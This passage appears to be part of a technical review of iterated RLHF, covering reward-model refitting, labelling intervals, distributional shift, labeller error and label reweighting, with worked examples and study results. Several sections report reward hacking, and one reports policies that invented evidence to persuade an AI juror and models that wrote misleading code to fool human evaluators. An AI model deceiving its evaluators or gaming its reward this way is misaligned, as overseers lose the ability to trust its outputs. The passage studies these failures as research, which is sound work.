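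**How to combine reward models.** Developers could avoid retraining on an ever larger pool of labels if they could merge the reward models instead. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the networks' weights to make a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest reward model alone, and neither matched training on the pooled labels. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better and came close to pooling by round 4. These two methods require running every past reward model on every response, so they reduce the compute needed for training but increase the compute needed for scoring.

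**Where to restart the policy.** Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in round 2, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. A run that sampled its labels in the same way but restarted from the reference policy improved every round.

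Continuing looked more promising in the small example because its formula assumes training can always bring back a kind of answer that has become rare. After long training, real policies tend to produce less varied responses, which leaves PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues give this as the reason the policy could not recover.

They also tried a compromise that starts each round part of the way back. Writing s_k for the starting weights in round k and w_k for the weights at the end of it, the rule is

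s_k = (1 − η) s_(k−1) + η w_(k−1)

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. A smaller η keeps more of the earlier starting point. On average, this method improved steadily over the four rounds, and it did better with the larger reward model. But it still performed worse than a full restart by the end, and it couldn't recover the seeds that had over-optimised most.

The case for restarting is probably weaker outside this experiment. Each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps with hardly any penalty, so the policy passed to the next round was often badly damaged. A developer who stopped near the peak would have a better policy to continue from, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. Restarting also throws away the previous round's policy training and limits how far the policy can get in any one round.

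Even the best combination didn't remove over-optimisation. With pooled labels and a full restart, the gap between the fitted reward model's score and the gold score narrowed in every round, but most methods gained little after the third. The averages didn't show all of the remaining gap. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full score distributions, after rescaling both reward models to the same mean and variance. The two distributions first moved closer as the policy came to resemble the one that had written the latest labelled responses. They then separated again at high KL in every round, and did so fastest in the first. This would be expected if each refit makes the reward model accurate around the previous policy, and training then moves the next policy out of that region.

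### Rounds without a separate reward model

A developer who uses DPO in rounds can skip fitting and combining reward models. Dong and colleagues published a recipe for this, meant for open-source projects that lack the memory for PPO, which has to hold several large networks in memory at once. Each round goes as follows.

1. Train a pair of policies on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Give both policies the same prompts and take one response from each.
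3. Obtain a preference label for each pair of responses.
4. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.

The two policies can differ, which helps when a developer wants comparisons to cover a wider range of responses. Labels are pooled by default.

In step 3, the fresh labels come from a preference model, because human labels were too expensive. Dong and colleagues trained the model on public datasets, starting from an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that the first response is better. They shuffled the order of the responses in its training data so that it wouldn't learn to favour whichever came first. On RewardBench, a public test of such models, it was right 98% of the time on ordinary chat, 95% on reasoning and 90% on safety, but only 66% on a set of deliberately difficult chat questions.

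The responses in each round are new, but the model that labels them is fitted to old comparisons and doesn't change. If the first round's reward model had labelled the second round's responses in the small example, it would have scored the padded answer higher in 98% of the 1,261 comparisons between a padded answer and a brief one. The developer would have thousands of new labels on the right responses, but nearly all of those involving padding would repeat the original mistake.

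The recipe can still help because ordinary DPO, unlike PPO, gets no feedback on the policy's own responses. Labelling those responses with a preference model provides that feedback, and the labels are useful wherever the preference model is still accurate. Dong and colleagues conjecture that it often is, because it generalises better than the policy does, much as a reader can often recognise a good answer without being able to write it.

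They also say that many studies have found that iterated training beats training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. When an AI judge supplied the labels, this result shows that it helps to judge the policy's own responses, but not that the judge stays accurate as the policy changes, particularly if another AI model with similar preferences scores the final comparison. Testing the judge's accuracy would require human labels on responses from the later rounds, and the recipe was designed to avoid paying for human labels.

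## How many policy updates to allow between labels

A developer who collects labels in rounds has to decide how long to train the policy before the next round. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off, where too short an interval wastes information in the labels and too long an interval lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They give no figure for a good interval. Experiments on over-optimisation make the danger of waiting too long clear enough, but what a short interval wastes is less obvious, and the most direct recent comparison favours very short intervals.

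### What a short interval can waste

Frequent labelling wastes labels if the developer discards the old ones. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, so each new batch replaced an old one. Developers who pool their labels, as Bai and colleagues did, don't have this problem.

Short gaps between labels can still waste the labellers' effort, because a policy that has barely changed writes much the same responses as before, and the new labels mostly repeat the old ones. In the example with brief, thorough and padded answers, the reward model scored padded answers 4 when they deserved −2. Suppose labellers compare 5,000 pairs at one of three points in that run. The best policy for β = 1 can stand in for a checkpoint midway through training, and the best policy for β = 0.5 can stand in for the policy at the end.

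| | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of padded answers | 0.1% | 4.5% | 64.6% |
| Comparisons of a padded answer with another kind | 10 | 426 | 2,286 |
| Standard error of the padded score | about 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Average true reward | 0.097 | 0.131 | −1.13 |

The standard error measures how precisely these comparisons would estimate the padded score if the other two scores were known. Before training, it would take more than 200,000 labels to get as many useful comparisons as 5,000 labels give midway. Waiting until the end halves the standard error again, but by then the policy is much worse than when it started. The best time to label is after the policy has begun to exploit an error in the reward model but before this has done the policy much harm.

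Spreading 50,000 labels over ten rounds costs no more in labelling than collecting them all at once. A shorter interval between labels raises the labelling bill only if the developer keeps the number of labels per round the same. But each round also takes time, and it takes computing to refit the reward model and perhaps to retrain the policy. If people need a week to label a batch and the policy then trains for two days, eight rounds last 72 days when nothing overlaps. An AI labeller removes most of the waiting, so computing becomes the main argument for fewer rounds.

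### Google DeepMind's comparison

Asghari and colleagues tested four RLHF methods in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, all starting from the same Gemma model. Three are serial, iterated and synchronous RLHF, which they call offline, periodic and online. The fourth is synchronous and also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the study, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that the labels come from a single simulator, which Google built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data.

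Asghari and colleagues measure success by win rate, which is how often the trained policy's response beats one from the policy before RLHF. They plot win rates against the number of labels and express the main result as a reduction in the number of labels needed.

| Method | Interval between labels | Pairs compared | Win rate for the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The whole run | From the reference policy | Lowest |
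| Periodic | 400 batches | From the policy at the start of the round | Well above offline |
| Online | 1 batch | Two at random from 16 current responses | Well above offline |
| Online with exploration | 1 batch | The most informative two of 16 current responses | Highest |

The method with exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 to match. Plain online and periodic training fell between the two.

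At 64 comparisons a batch, 200,000 labels make 3,125 batches, or seven full periodic rounds of 400 batches and a shorter eighth. But 20,000 labels make only 313 batches, so a periodic run is still in its first round and is identical to an offline run. The headline result is therefore no evidence that a 400-batch interval is too long. The only evidence on that question is the later parts of the curves and Asghari and colleagues' statement that periodic updating helps more as the period shrinks.

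### The computing cost of short periods

The periodic method retrains from scratch on all the labels so far, so if each retraining makes one pass over them, the first round processes 400 batches, the next 800, and so on. The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Period, in batches | Rounds | Batches processed in total | Compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 1 | 3,125 | 1 |
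| 400 | 8 | 14,325 | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 32 | 52,725 | 17 times |
| 10 | 313 | 491,405 | 157 times |
| 1 | 3,125 | 4,884,375 | 1,563 times |

Asghari and colleagues' online method avoids this by never restarting training. When a batch of 64 labels arrives, the reward model takes one step from its current weights, and then the policy takes two. The policy's first step uses the 64 labelled prompts, with four ordered pairs of responses for each: the labelled pair, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and the reverse of each pair. The second step uses 64 new, unlabelled prompts and relies on the reward model to rank the responses. The 64 labels therefore support 512 pairs in the policy's training.

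The online method got better results than offline RLHF from the same number of labels, even though Casper and colleagues' worry about waste should apply most strongly to it, since its reward model takes only one step on each label. It seems that a label on the current policy's responses, used once, can be more useful than a label on the reference policy's responses.

The result also limits how far we can generalize Wolf and colleagues' finding that continuing from the latest policy was the worst way to start a new round. Their policies trained for 6,000 steps between refits, whereas in the DeepMind runs the reward model was updated before the policy had changed much. Continuing from the latest policy may be safe when the interval is that short.

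### Why earlier online runs collapsed

Asghari and colleagues report an older problem with short intervals, in which previous online algorithms would improve for some number of batches and then "tank". A developer could go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but in their tests both gave worse results than fixing the cause.

Their fix changes the signal that the policy trains on. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the signal is

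signal = P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where P is the reward model's predicted probability and ε is a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A KL penalty applies as well. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the two responses get signals of 0.23 and −0.23. If ε were 0.02, they would get 0.25 and −0.21.

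The effect of such a small nudge is a little surprising. When responses are random samples from the policy, adding a constant to every signal leaves the average update unchanged, because the pushes towards different responses cancel. The nudge plausibly matters because it weakens the updates that push responses down. A response's log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, and a policy that keeps pushing its own responses down may write something worse that it has not yet sampled. The algorithm also picks most of its pairs for their extreme scores, so the pushes don't cancel exactly.

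Those runs collapsed even though the reward model had just trained on the current policy's responses. Fresh labels evidently don't prevent collapse when the training algorithm is unstable, and a researcher who tried a one-batch interval without the nudge might wrongly blame the interval. The nudge also makes the schedules harder to compare. Asghari and colleagues describe the offline and periodic runs as using the original rule without it, so the online method's advantage may not come from timing alone.

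The reward model also matters. Updating the policy directly from each batch of labels, without a reward model, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with the full online method.

### How much comes from choosing better pairs

The fourth method keeps the one-batch interval and changes which responses the labeller sees. Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs. To choose one, Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each network estimates the probability that one response will beat another. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair for which these estimates vary most across the networks.

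One of their prompts is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so labeling it would add almost no information. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral". Random selection uses many labels on pairs like the first, even when the responses come from the current policy.

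Since both methods label every batch, the gap between plain online training and online training with exploration comes mostly from the choice of pairs. The exploration method also gives the reward model a larger final layer for its main score, which may also contribute. The gap between offline and plain online training comes mostly from timing, subject to the doubt about the nudge. The tenfold saving combines both gaps, so it does not measure the benefit of a shorter interval alone.

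A run with exploration but no policy updates between labels would have helped separate their effects. Other experiments partly fill the gap. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that an agent fitting its reward model as labels arrived needed far fewer labels when it chose its questions well, and that both the uncertainty estimates and how the agent used them were critical. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing pairs within a single round of DPO, so the timing was the same for each. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model labelled one pair. Choosing the pair with the closest implied rewards worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the widest gap worked worse.

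Selecting examples deliberately doesn't always help. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) selected the responses on which an AI grader was most uncertain or disagreed most with an expert, but neither method improved the grader more than random selection did. However, they were choosing five or ten examples to put in the grader's prompt or to write its rubric from, which may be too few for selection to matter.

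A pair that is informative now may not be after the next thousand labels, so uncertainty estimates go out of date along with the reward model. Choosing all the pairs at the start of a long round therefore probably loses some of the benefit of exploration.

### From ten times to a thousand

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method trained on one million labels would match offline RLHF trained on a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fit each method's win rate, after n labels, with

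w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly it then approaches 100%. If the exploration method has a larger b than offline RLHF, its advantage grows without limit as labels are added.

For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, the exploration method's b has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.9, the saving at a million labels would be about 340 times. Both figures also depend on the same curves holding far outside the data, since a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as 200,000. A synchronous run on a million labels would also have to stay stable for 15,625 batches.

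The Weekly Salt is roughly right to accept the gain measured in this simulator but doubt that the projected gain would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models. Real annotators are the biggest uncertainty for the choice of interval, because the simulator returns each batch of labels immediately and the experiment doesn't count the time a short interval would add in waiting for them.

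### Older responses with a fixed scorer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, seem at first to reach a different conclusion about short intervals. They used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on responses written by a separate copy of it. After every s updates, they replaced the copy's weights with the trained model's. At s = 1, the latest policy wrote every response, while in an offline run the starting model wrote them all.

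A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For open-ended chat, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed each training pair. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests in which a GPT-4 model judges chat responses.

| Updates between copies (s) | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
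| Offline | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Every version that refreshed its responses beat the offline one. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, since the scores differed by at most about two points, with standard errors a little over one. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that fully online training may be unnecessary.

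The results for chat are less clear. The Arena-Hard score at s = 10 is seven points below the score at s = 1, well outside the stated margins of about two points, but a different GPT-4 judge put the two within two points of each other. Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 100 too unstable to use. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass through the data and 100 made about three before the responses changed. Whether an interval is long therefore depends on the number of prompts.

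None of this tests how long a learned reward model stays accurate, because the scorer never changed. The mathematics checker can't go out of date, and although Athene-RM-8B can become inaccurate as the policy changes, it would do so at s = 1 as well as at s = 10. The chat policies in the online and semi-online runs wrote longer and longer responses, which exploited the reward model's preference for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing a checkpoint.

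The result is more useful to a developer who runs DPO in rounds with reliable labellers. If Athene-RM-8B's rankings count as the labels, the policy learned from labels on responses up to ten updates old with little loss in performance. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit between rounds. With PPO and a fitted reward model, the safe interval between labels could be much shorter or longer. Longer intervals save time, because many processors can generate and score all the responses for an interval in parallel.

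### Ways to set the interval

In practice, the labeling schedule often determines how many policy updates happen between labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as usually an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly update the labels, reward models, evaluation prompts and safety policies. When labels arrive weekly, as they did for Llama 2 and Anthropic's early assistant, developers make as many policy updates as fit between deliveries. A developer with more control over the schedule could use one of several rules.

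| Rule | When labelling happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | After a set number of updates | Asghari and colleagues tried 1 and 400 batches; Ye and Benton tried a few hundred steps |
| Front-loaded schedule | Mostly early in the run | Yang and colleagues found it the best of three allocations |
| KL threshold | When the policy has moved a set distance | A suggested gauge, apparently untested as a trigger |
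| Fall in quality | When fresh grades drop | Ye and Benton tested it |
| Fall in reward-model accuracy | When the reward model mispredicts fresh labels | Apparently untested as a trigger |

Allowing a fixed number of policy updates between labels is the simplest rule, but the number is hard to transfer from one run to another. When Ye and Benton trained policies against an AI grader, quality peaked within a few hundred steps, but the exact point varied widely between runs.

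Front-loading labels goes back to Christiano and colleagues' falling label rate and Ziegler and colleagues' formula l(n). Yang, Cui and colleagues tested the idea more directly by comparing rising, constant and falling label budgets across rounds of iterated DPO. The falling budget did best, possibly because every later round benefits from an early label if the developer keeps it. But their policy had already trained on 10,000 labelled examples before the first round, and a fixed gold reward model supplied the labels, so the result may not hold when people judge a policy that has learned new ways to mislead the reward model.

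A KL threshold can give the opposite schedule, with fewer and fewer steps between labels. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL grew with the square of the number of steps. If a developer collected labels every time the policy moved another 5 nats from the reference policy, and the first 5 nats took 1,000 steps, the next 5 would take 414 and the 5 after that 318. It makes more sense to measure from the policy that wrote the most recently labeled responses, because the reward model has just trained on them. But if the policy keeps moving at a steady pace, that rule amounts to a fixed number of updates between labels.

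Ye and Benton decide when to update the grader by measuring quality directly. In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote short stories, a copy of the same model graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. Every 50 training steps, they collected 100 new grades from the expert. If the average had fallen by at least a standard deviation since the last checkpoint, they stopped training and used the expert's written feedback to improve the grader's instructions. They checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

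Most of the expert grades went to tracking quality and choosing between candidate graders. Each choice used 800 grades, whereas writing a new set of instructions took only 10. The method recovered up to 35% of the improvement from training directly on expert grades, with about one-fiftieth as many grades. Nearly all of the gain came before the second update to the grader.

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full written judgements every few hundred steps, with no trigger, worked better. On stories, this recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and all of it with 3 times fewer. The results didn't depend much on the exact interval, within a reasonable range, which suggests that a better reward model makes the interval matter less. These results aren't evidence that fixed intervals beat triggers, because the method of updating the grader changed too.

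The remaining rule is to check the reward model's accuracy on a few fresh labels. Raw accuracy can mislead because it also falls when responses are harder to tell apart, as they probably were in Bai and colleagues' later comparisons. Calibration is a fairer check because it measures only whether the reward model is right as often as its predicted probabilities imply.

In the padded-answer example, suppose labellers compare 100 random pairs at the midway checkpoint. About 41 of the pairs contain two different kinds of answer. On those, the reward model's predicted accuracy is 78% but its actual accuracy is only 60%, a gap of nearly three standard errors. So 100 labels would probably expose the problem while true reward was still higher than before training. A real reward model's errors would seldom be this large, and detecting smaller ones would take many more labels.

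A reward model that passes such a check can still fail soon afterwards. Some of Ye and Benton's updated graders agreed reasonably well with the expert at first, but the policy quickly over-optimised against them. A developer therefore has to repeat the check, but can reuse the labels. Ye and Benton added the grades from their checks to the pool they used for the next update.

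## What fresh labels do not repair

Fresh labels neither reveal nor correct two kinds of error. The reward model may underrate good responses that the policy now writes too rarely for anyone to label, and the labellers may prefer the wrong response.

### Why underrated responses disappear

Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on the current policy's samples is prone to "auto-induced distributional shift". The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), where it means a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's example is a news feed that predicts which articles users will click. The feed can become more accurate by learning to predict better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

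In RLHF, the inputs are the labelled responses. Casper and colleagues expect overrated features to become more common in these responses and underrated ones to vanish. This shift is a side effect of training the policy to score well, and unlike the news feed, the reward model doesn't get better results from it.

The example with brief, thorough and padded answers shows how lopsided this is. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's answers are of a fourth kind, taken from the thorough answers' share. In these clarifying answers, the policy asks the user what is wrong before giving advice. They deserve a score of 3, but the reward model gives them −3, so it underrates them by six points, as much as it overrates padded answers. The two rounds run as before, at β = 0.5, with 5,000 comparisons in each and a restart from the reference policy.

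| | Reference policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | If every score were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answers per 10,000 | 10 | 6,473 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clarifying answers per 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 1,990 |
| Average true reward | 0.099 | −1.14 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The refit corrects the score for padded answers, as before. But the chance that labellers see even one clarifying answer after round 1 is about 1 in 190, so the score for clarifying answers stays at −3. After round 2, the reward model correctly scores nearly everything the policy writes, and a calibration check on fresh labels would find no problem, even though the policy gets less than half the true reward it could.

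Milder mistakes are easier to recover from. If the reward model scored clarifying answers 0 instead of −3, the policy would still write about two such answers per 10,000 after round 1 and six after round 2. Labellers would see a few in each round, and their score could slowly rise.

RLHF also tends to lower a real policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. Bai and colleagues worried about this when they planned their weekly rounds. Casper and colleagues add that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

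### Keeping rare responses in the data

One countermeasure is to collect responses from several policies. Bai and colleagues did this by simultaneously deploying snapshots from different rounds and points in training, though they call it only a partial solution. In the example, suppose the reference policy writes one response in each of the 5,000 pairs and the trained policy writes the other. About five of the pairs would then contain a clarifying answer, usually next to a padded one. Labellers would choose the clarifying answer more than 99% of the time, while the reward model gives it about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being chosen. Each of those labels would produce a large update against the mistake, but five might still not be enough to correct it.

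The best evidence for mixing policies comes from simulated control tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a faulty hand-written reward function and learns a correction to it from preference labels. Each label compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed second policy. The paper tests this method on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small tomato-watering game.

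A rival method took both sides of each comparison from the current policy, choosing the pairs whose reward estimates were most uncertain. Even with the same loss function as the repair method, it learned less from the same number of labels on every task except traffic control. The repair method still matched or beat all the alternatives when its second policy was randomly initialised.

The insulin task most closely resembles the clarifying answers, because its hand-written reward was based mostly on the cost of treatment and so penalised the policies that were best for patients. The repair method still did better than the alternatives. This may be because the second policy imitated a few expert demonstrations, so the comparisons kept including treatment that the current policy had learned to avoid. But a program supplied the labels from the true reward, and the results average only three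 random seeds, so they are indirect evidence for language models.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also keep all their old labels, as do most of the developers who train in rounds. Old labels stop a corrected mistake from coming back, but they are less useful against a mistake they failed to prevent. The first batch in the example already contained about ten clarifying answers, and the reward model still underrated them.

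Developers can also sample at a higher temperature, which flattens the policy's probabilities so that unlikely tokens appear more often. If each kind of answer were a single response, a temperature of 2 would raise the share of clarifying answers after round 1 from 1 in 1.9 million to about 1 in 2,200. A higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Ziegler and colleagues instead lowered the temperature to between 0.5 and 0.7 to improve the quality of their samples.

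### Training a new policy on an old reward model

Gaps in the labelled data may do little harm to the policy that generated the data, since it seldom encounters the situations that are missing. They matter more if a developer uses the same reward model to train another policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from random weights. They then measured both policies by the true reward, which they had also used to generate the simulated labels.

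Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward mostly for running forward. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, but total policy training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. The policy therefore trained for about 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. They trained ten reward models for each setting and five new policies on each model.

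Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. In one of the longest runs, the labelled clips mostly showed good running, whereas those in a short run covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and saw too few examples of the transition from bad to good, which is what an untrained policy needs to learn. The original policy's results did not show that a longer relabelling interval had made the reward model less useful.

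The errors were easier to see in a second environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in one half. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the labels put few limits on the reward model's scores for the other half. The reward model scored some cells in that other half higher than any cell in the correct one. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging the scores of five reward models removed these failures, although it hardly changed how well the original policies did.

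In a smaller grid, longer training did not clearly harm new policies, so the HalfCheetah result doesn't hold everywhere. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their tasks are simple and that the same fixes may not work at a larger scale. The test is usually easier for language models, because a policy that restarts from the reference policy begins with responses that the first round of labels covered, provided the developer has kept those labels. Reusing a reward model on a different pretrained model is riskier.

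Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test with their repaired reward functions and got much better results. New policies with different random seeds came close to the best possible performance on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. Training for longer than during the repair did no harm on traffic control and improved the pandemic policy, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair.

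This is consistent with the earlier failures because the two reward models started differently. A hand-written reward gives most behaviour a sensible score before any labelling, while a network trained from scratch can give almost any score to unlabelled behaviour. Comparisons with a second policy may also have kept mediocre behaviour in the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report the retraining test only for their full method, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

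### When the labellers are wrong

So far the labels have been correct on average. Real labellers also make mistakes, and their mistakes go into every new batch. Let h(y) be the score that would match the labellers' actual choices, and let u(y) now be the score that would match what they would choose if they fully understood each response. The reward model's total error is then

r(y) − u(y) = (r(y) − h(y)) + (h(y) − u(y))

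Fresh labels reduce the first bracket, reward-model error, but not the second, labeller error. With unlimited labels on every kind of response, r would equal h, leaving only labeller error. Training would then favour responses the labellers overrate, just as it favours those the reward model overrates. Fresh labels can even make things worse, because a more accurate model of the labellers reproduces their mistakes more closely.

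Random labelling errors do less damage than biases that most labellers share. If labellers pick the wrong response by accident 10% of the time, a true reward difference of two points looks like 1.4, but the better response still scores higher. A shared bias can reverse the order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent labellers in two RLHF datasets were biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining labellers were right, but it shows that the inconsistency wasn't just noise that averages out.

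Ziegler and colleagues ran into labeller error even though they collected labels throughout training. Their summarisation policies learned to copy, and those trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts (TL;DR) and 98% of the time on news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

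Some of that preference was reasonable. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. A version that started from supervised fine-tuning copied far less, but only 11 of its summaries were accurate on TL;DR and 20 on CNN/Daily Mail.

But the labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to a human-written summary, 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail, which accuracy alone can't easily explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. As the policy copied more, each refit of the reward model would have learned the same shortcut from newer examples.

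The same pool of labellers provided the training labels and judged the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous" because it shows only that a policy suits those labellers. This weakens their finding that fresh labels produced better summaries, since part of the advantage may have come from matching the labellers' tendency to favour copied text more closely.

### When the policy learns to persuade

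Training can also lead a policy to cause new mistakes in its evaluator. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three messages. The reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

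With a juror who started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. It invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after. It also invented claims more often when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, neither of which it had trained on.

An outdated reward model can't explain this, because the juror judged each message when the policy wrote it. Not all of the inventions were deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them as fact, even though the inventions had become more obvious.

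The juror was an AI model, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar problem with human evaluators. On a programming task, the trained models wrote code that was partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators had designed. The code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), human-judged performance rose by 9.4 points in that work, while true performance fell by 1.8. If those evaluators had supplied fresh labels, many of the labels would have favoured the misleading answers.

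A policy could also change what its evaluators want. Krueger and colleagues point out that whenever training uses human feedback, a system can improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. They demonstrated this kind of drift only in a simulated news feed, where it grew when an outer procedure kept copying the best-performing recommenders. Developers might create a similar pressure by repeatedly keeping whichever assistant its regular users rate highest.

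New labels correct labeller error only if the judgements behind them are better. The model that played the juror later audited the transcripts, and as auditor it identified the invented claims. Evaluators may therefore catch much more when they have a specific list of faults to look for. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, some training on honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones.

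Another option is to give the evaluator a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy on mathematics problems using a weaker, fixed AI judge. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. When the policy also learned to write critiques of its own solutions for the judge to read, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. The critiques needed a word limit, because without one they grew much longer and the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem.

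## Keeping the reward model usable without new human labels

A developer who can't afford more human labels may still want to keep training the policy. Researchers have tried reweighting the old labels, lowering scores that look unreliable, updating the reward model on the policy's own responses, and leaving the judging to an AI model or a program. All of these can delay over-optimisation in some settings, but none of them provides a person's judgement of what the policy has only recently begun to write.

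### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues make an old label count for more if the current policy is likely to write the responses it covers. For a labelled pair a and b, the importance weight is

w(a, b) = π(a)π(b) / (ρ(a)ρ(b))

Here π is the current policy and ρ is the reference policy, which generated the pair. A labeller's preference between a and b doesn't depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the ratio. Engineers then refit the reward model with the usual loss, multiplying each pair's term by its weight.

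Without the weights, the reward model is an inconsistent estimate, because even unlimited labels on ρ's responses wouldn't make it the best available reward model for π. The weights correct this because the weighted average over ρ's pairs equals, in expectation, the unweighted average over π's pairs.

For the policy trained at β = 0.5 in the example with brief, thorough and padded answers, a comparison between a padded and a brief answer gets a weight of 140, one between a padded and a thorough answer gets 1,035, and one between a brief and a thorough answer gets 0.35. The first batch of 5,000 comparisons includes about ten between a padded answer and another kind. The weights make those ten count as much as the 2,286 such comparisons in a fresh batch, but the score for padded answers remains very uncertain because it still depends on only ten labels. A labeller has about a 5% chance of preferring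 a padded answer to a thorough one, and if that happened, that one label would count as 1,035.

Real texts give far more extreme ratios, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by capping the ratio at 10 and raising it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.002, and a pair that has become a trillion times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.97. Each refit in their language-model experiments therefore minimised almost the same loss as the first fit.

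Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be impractical, so they refit it every k updates. In the main runs, each stage of policy training lasted 100,000 samples. At each refit, they also reset the value function and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the reference policy. An eight-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and compared the results with the reference responses in each dataset.

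| Task and policy | Win rate, ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
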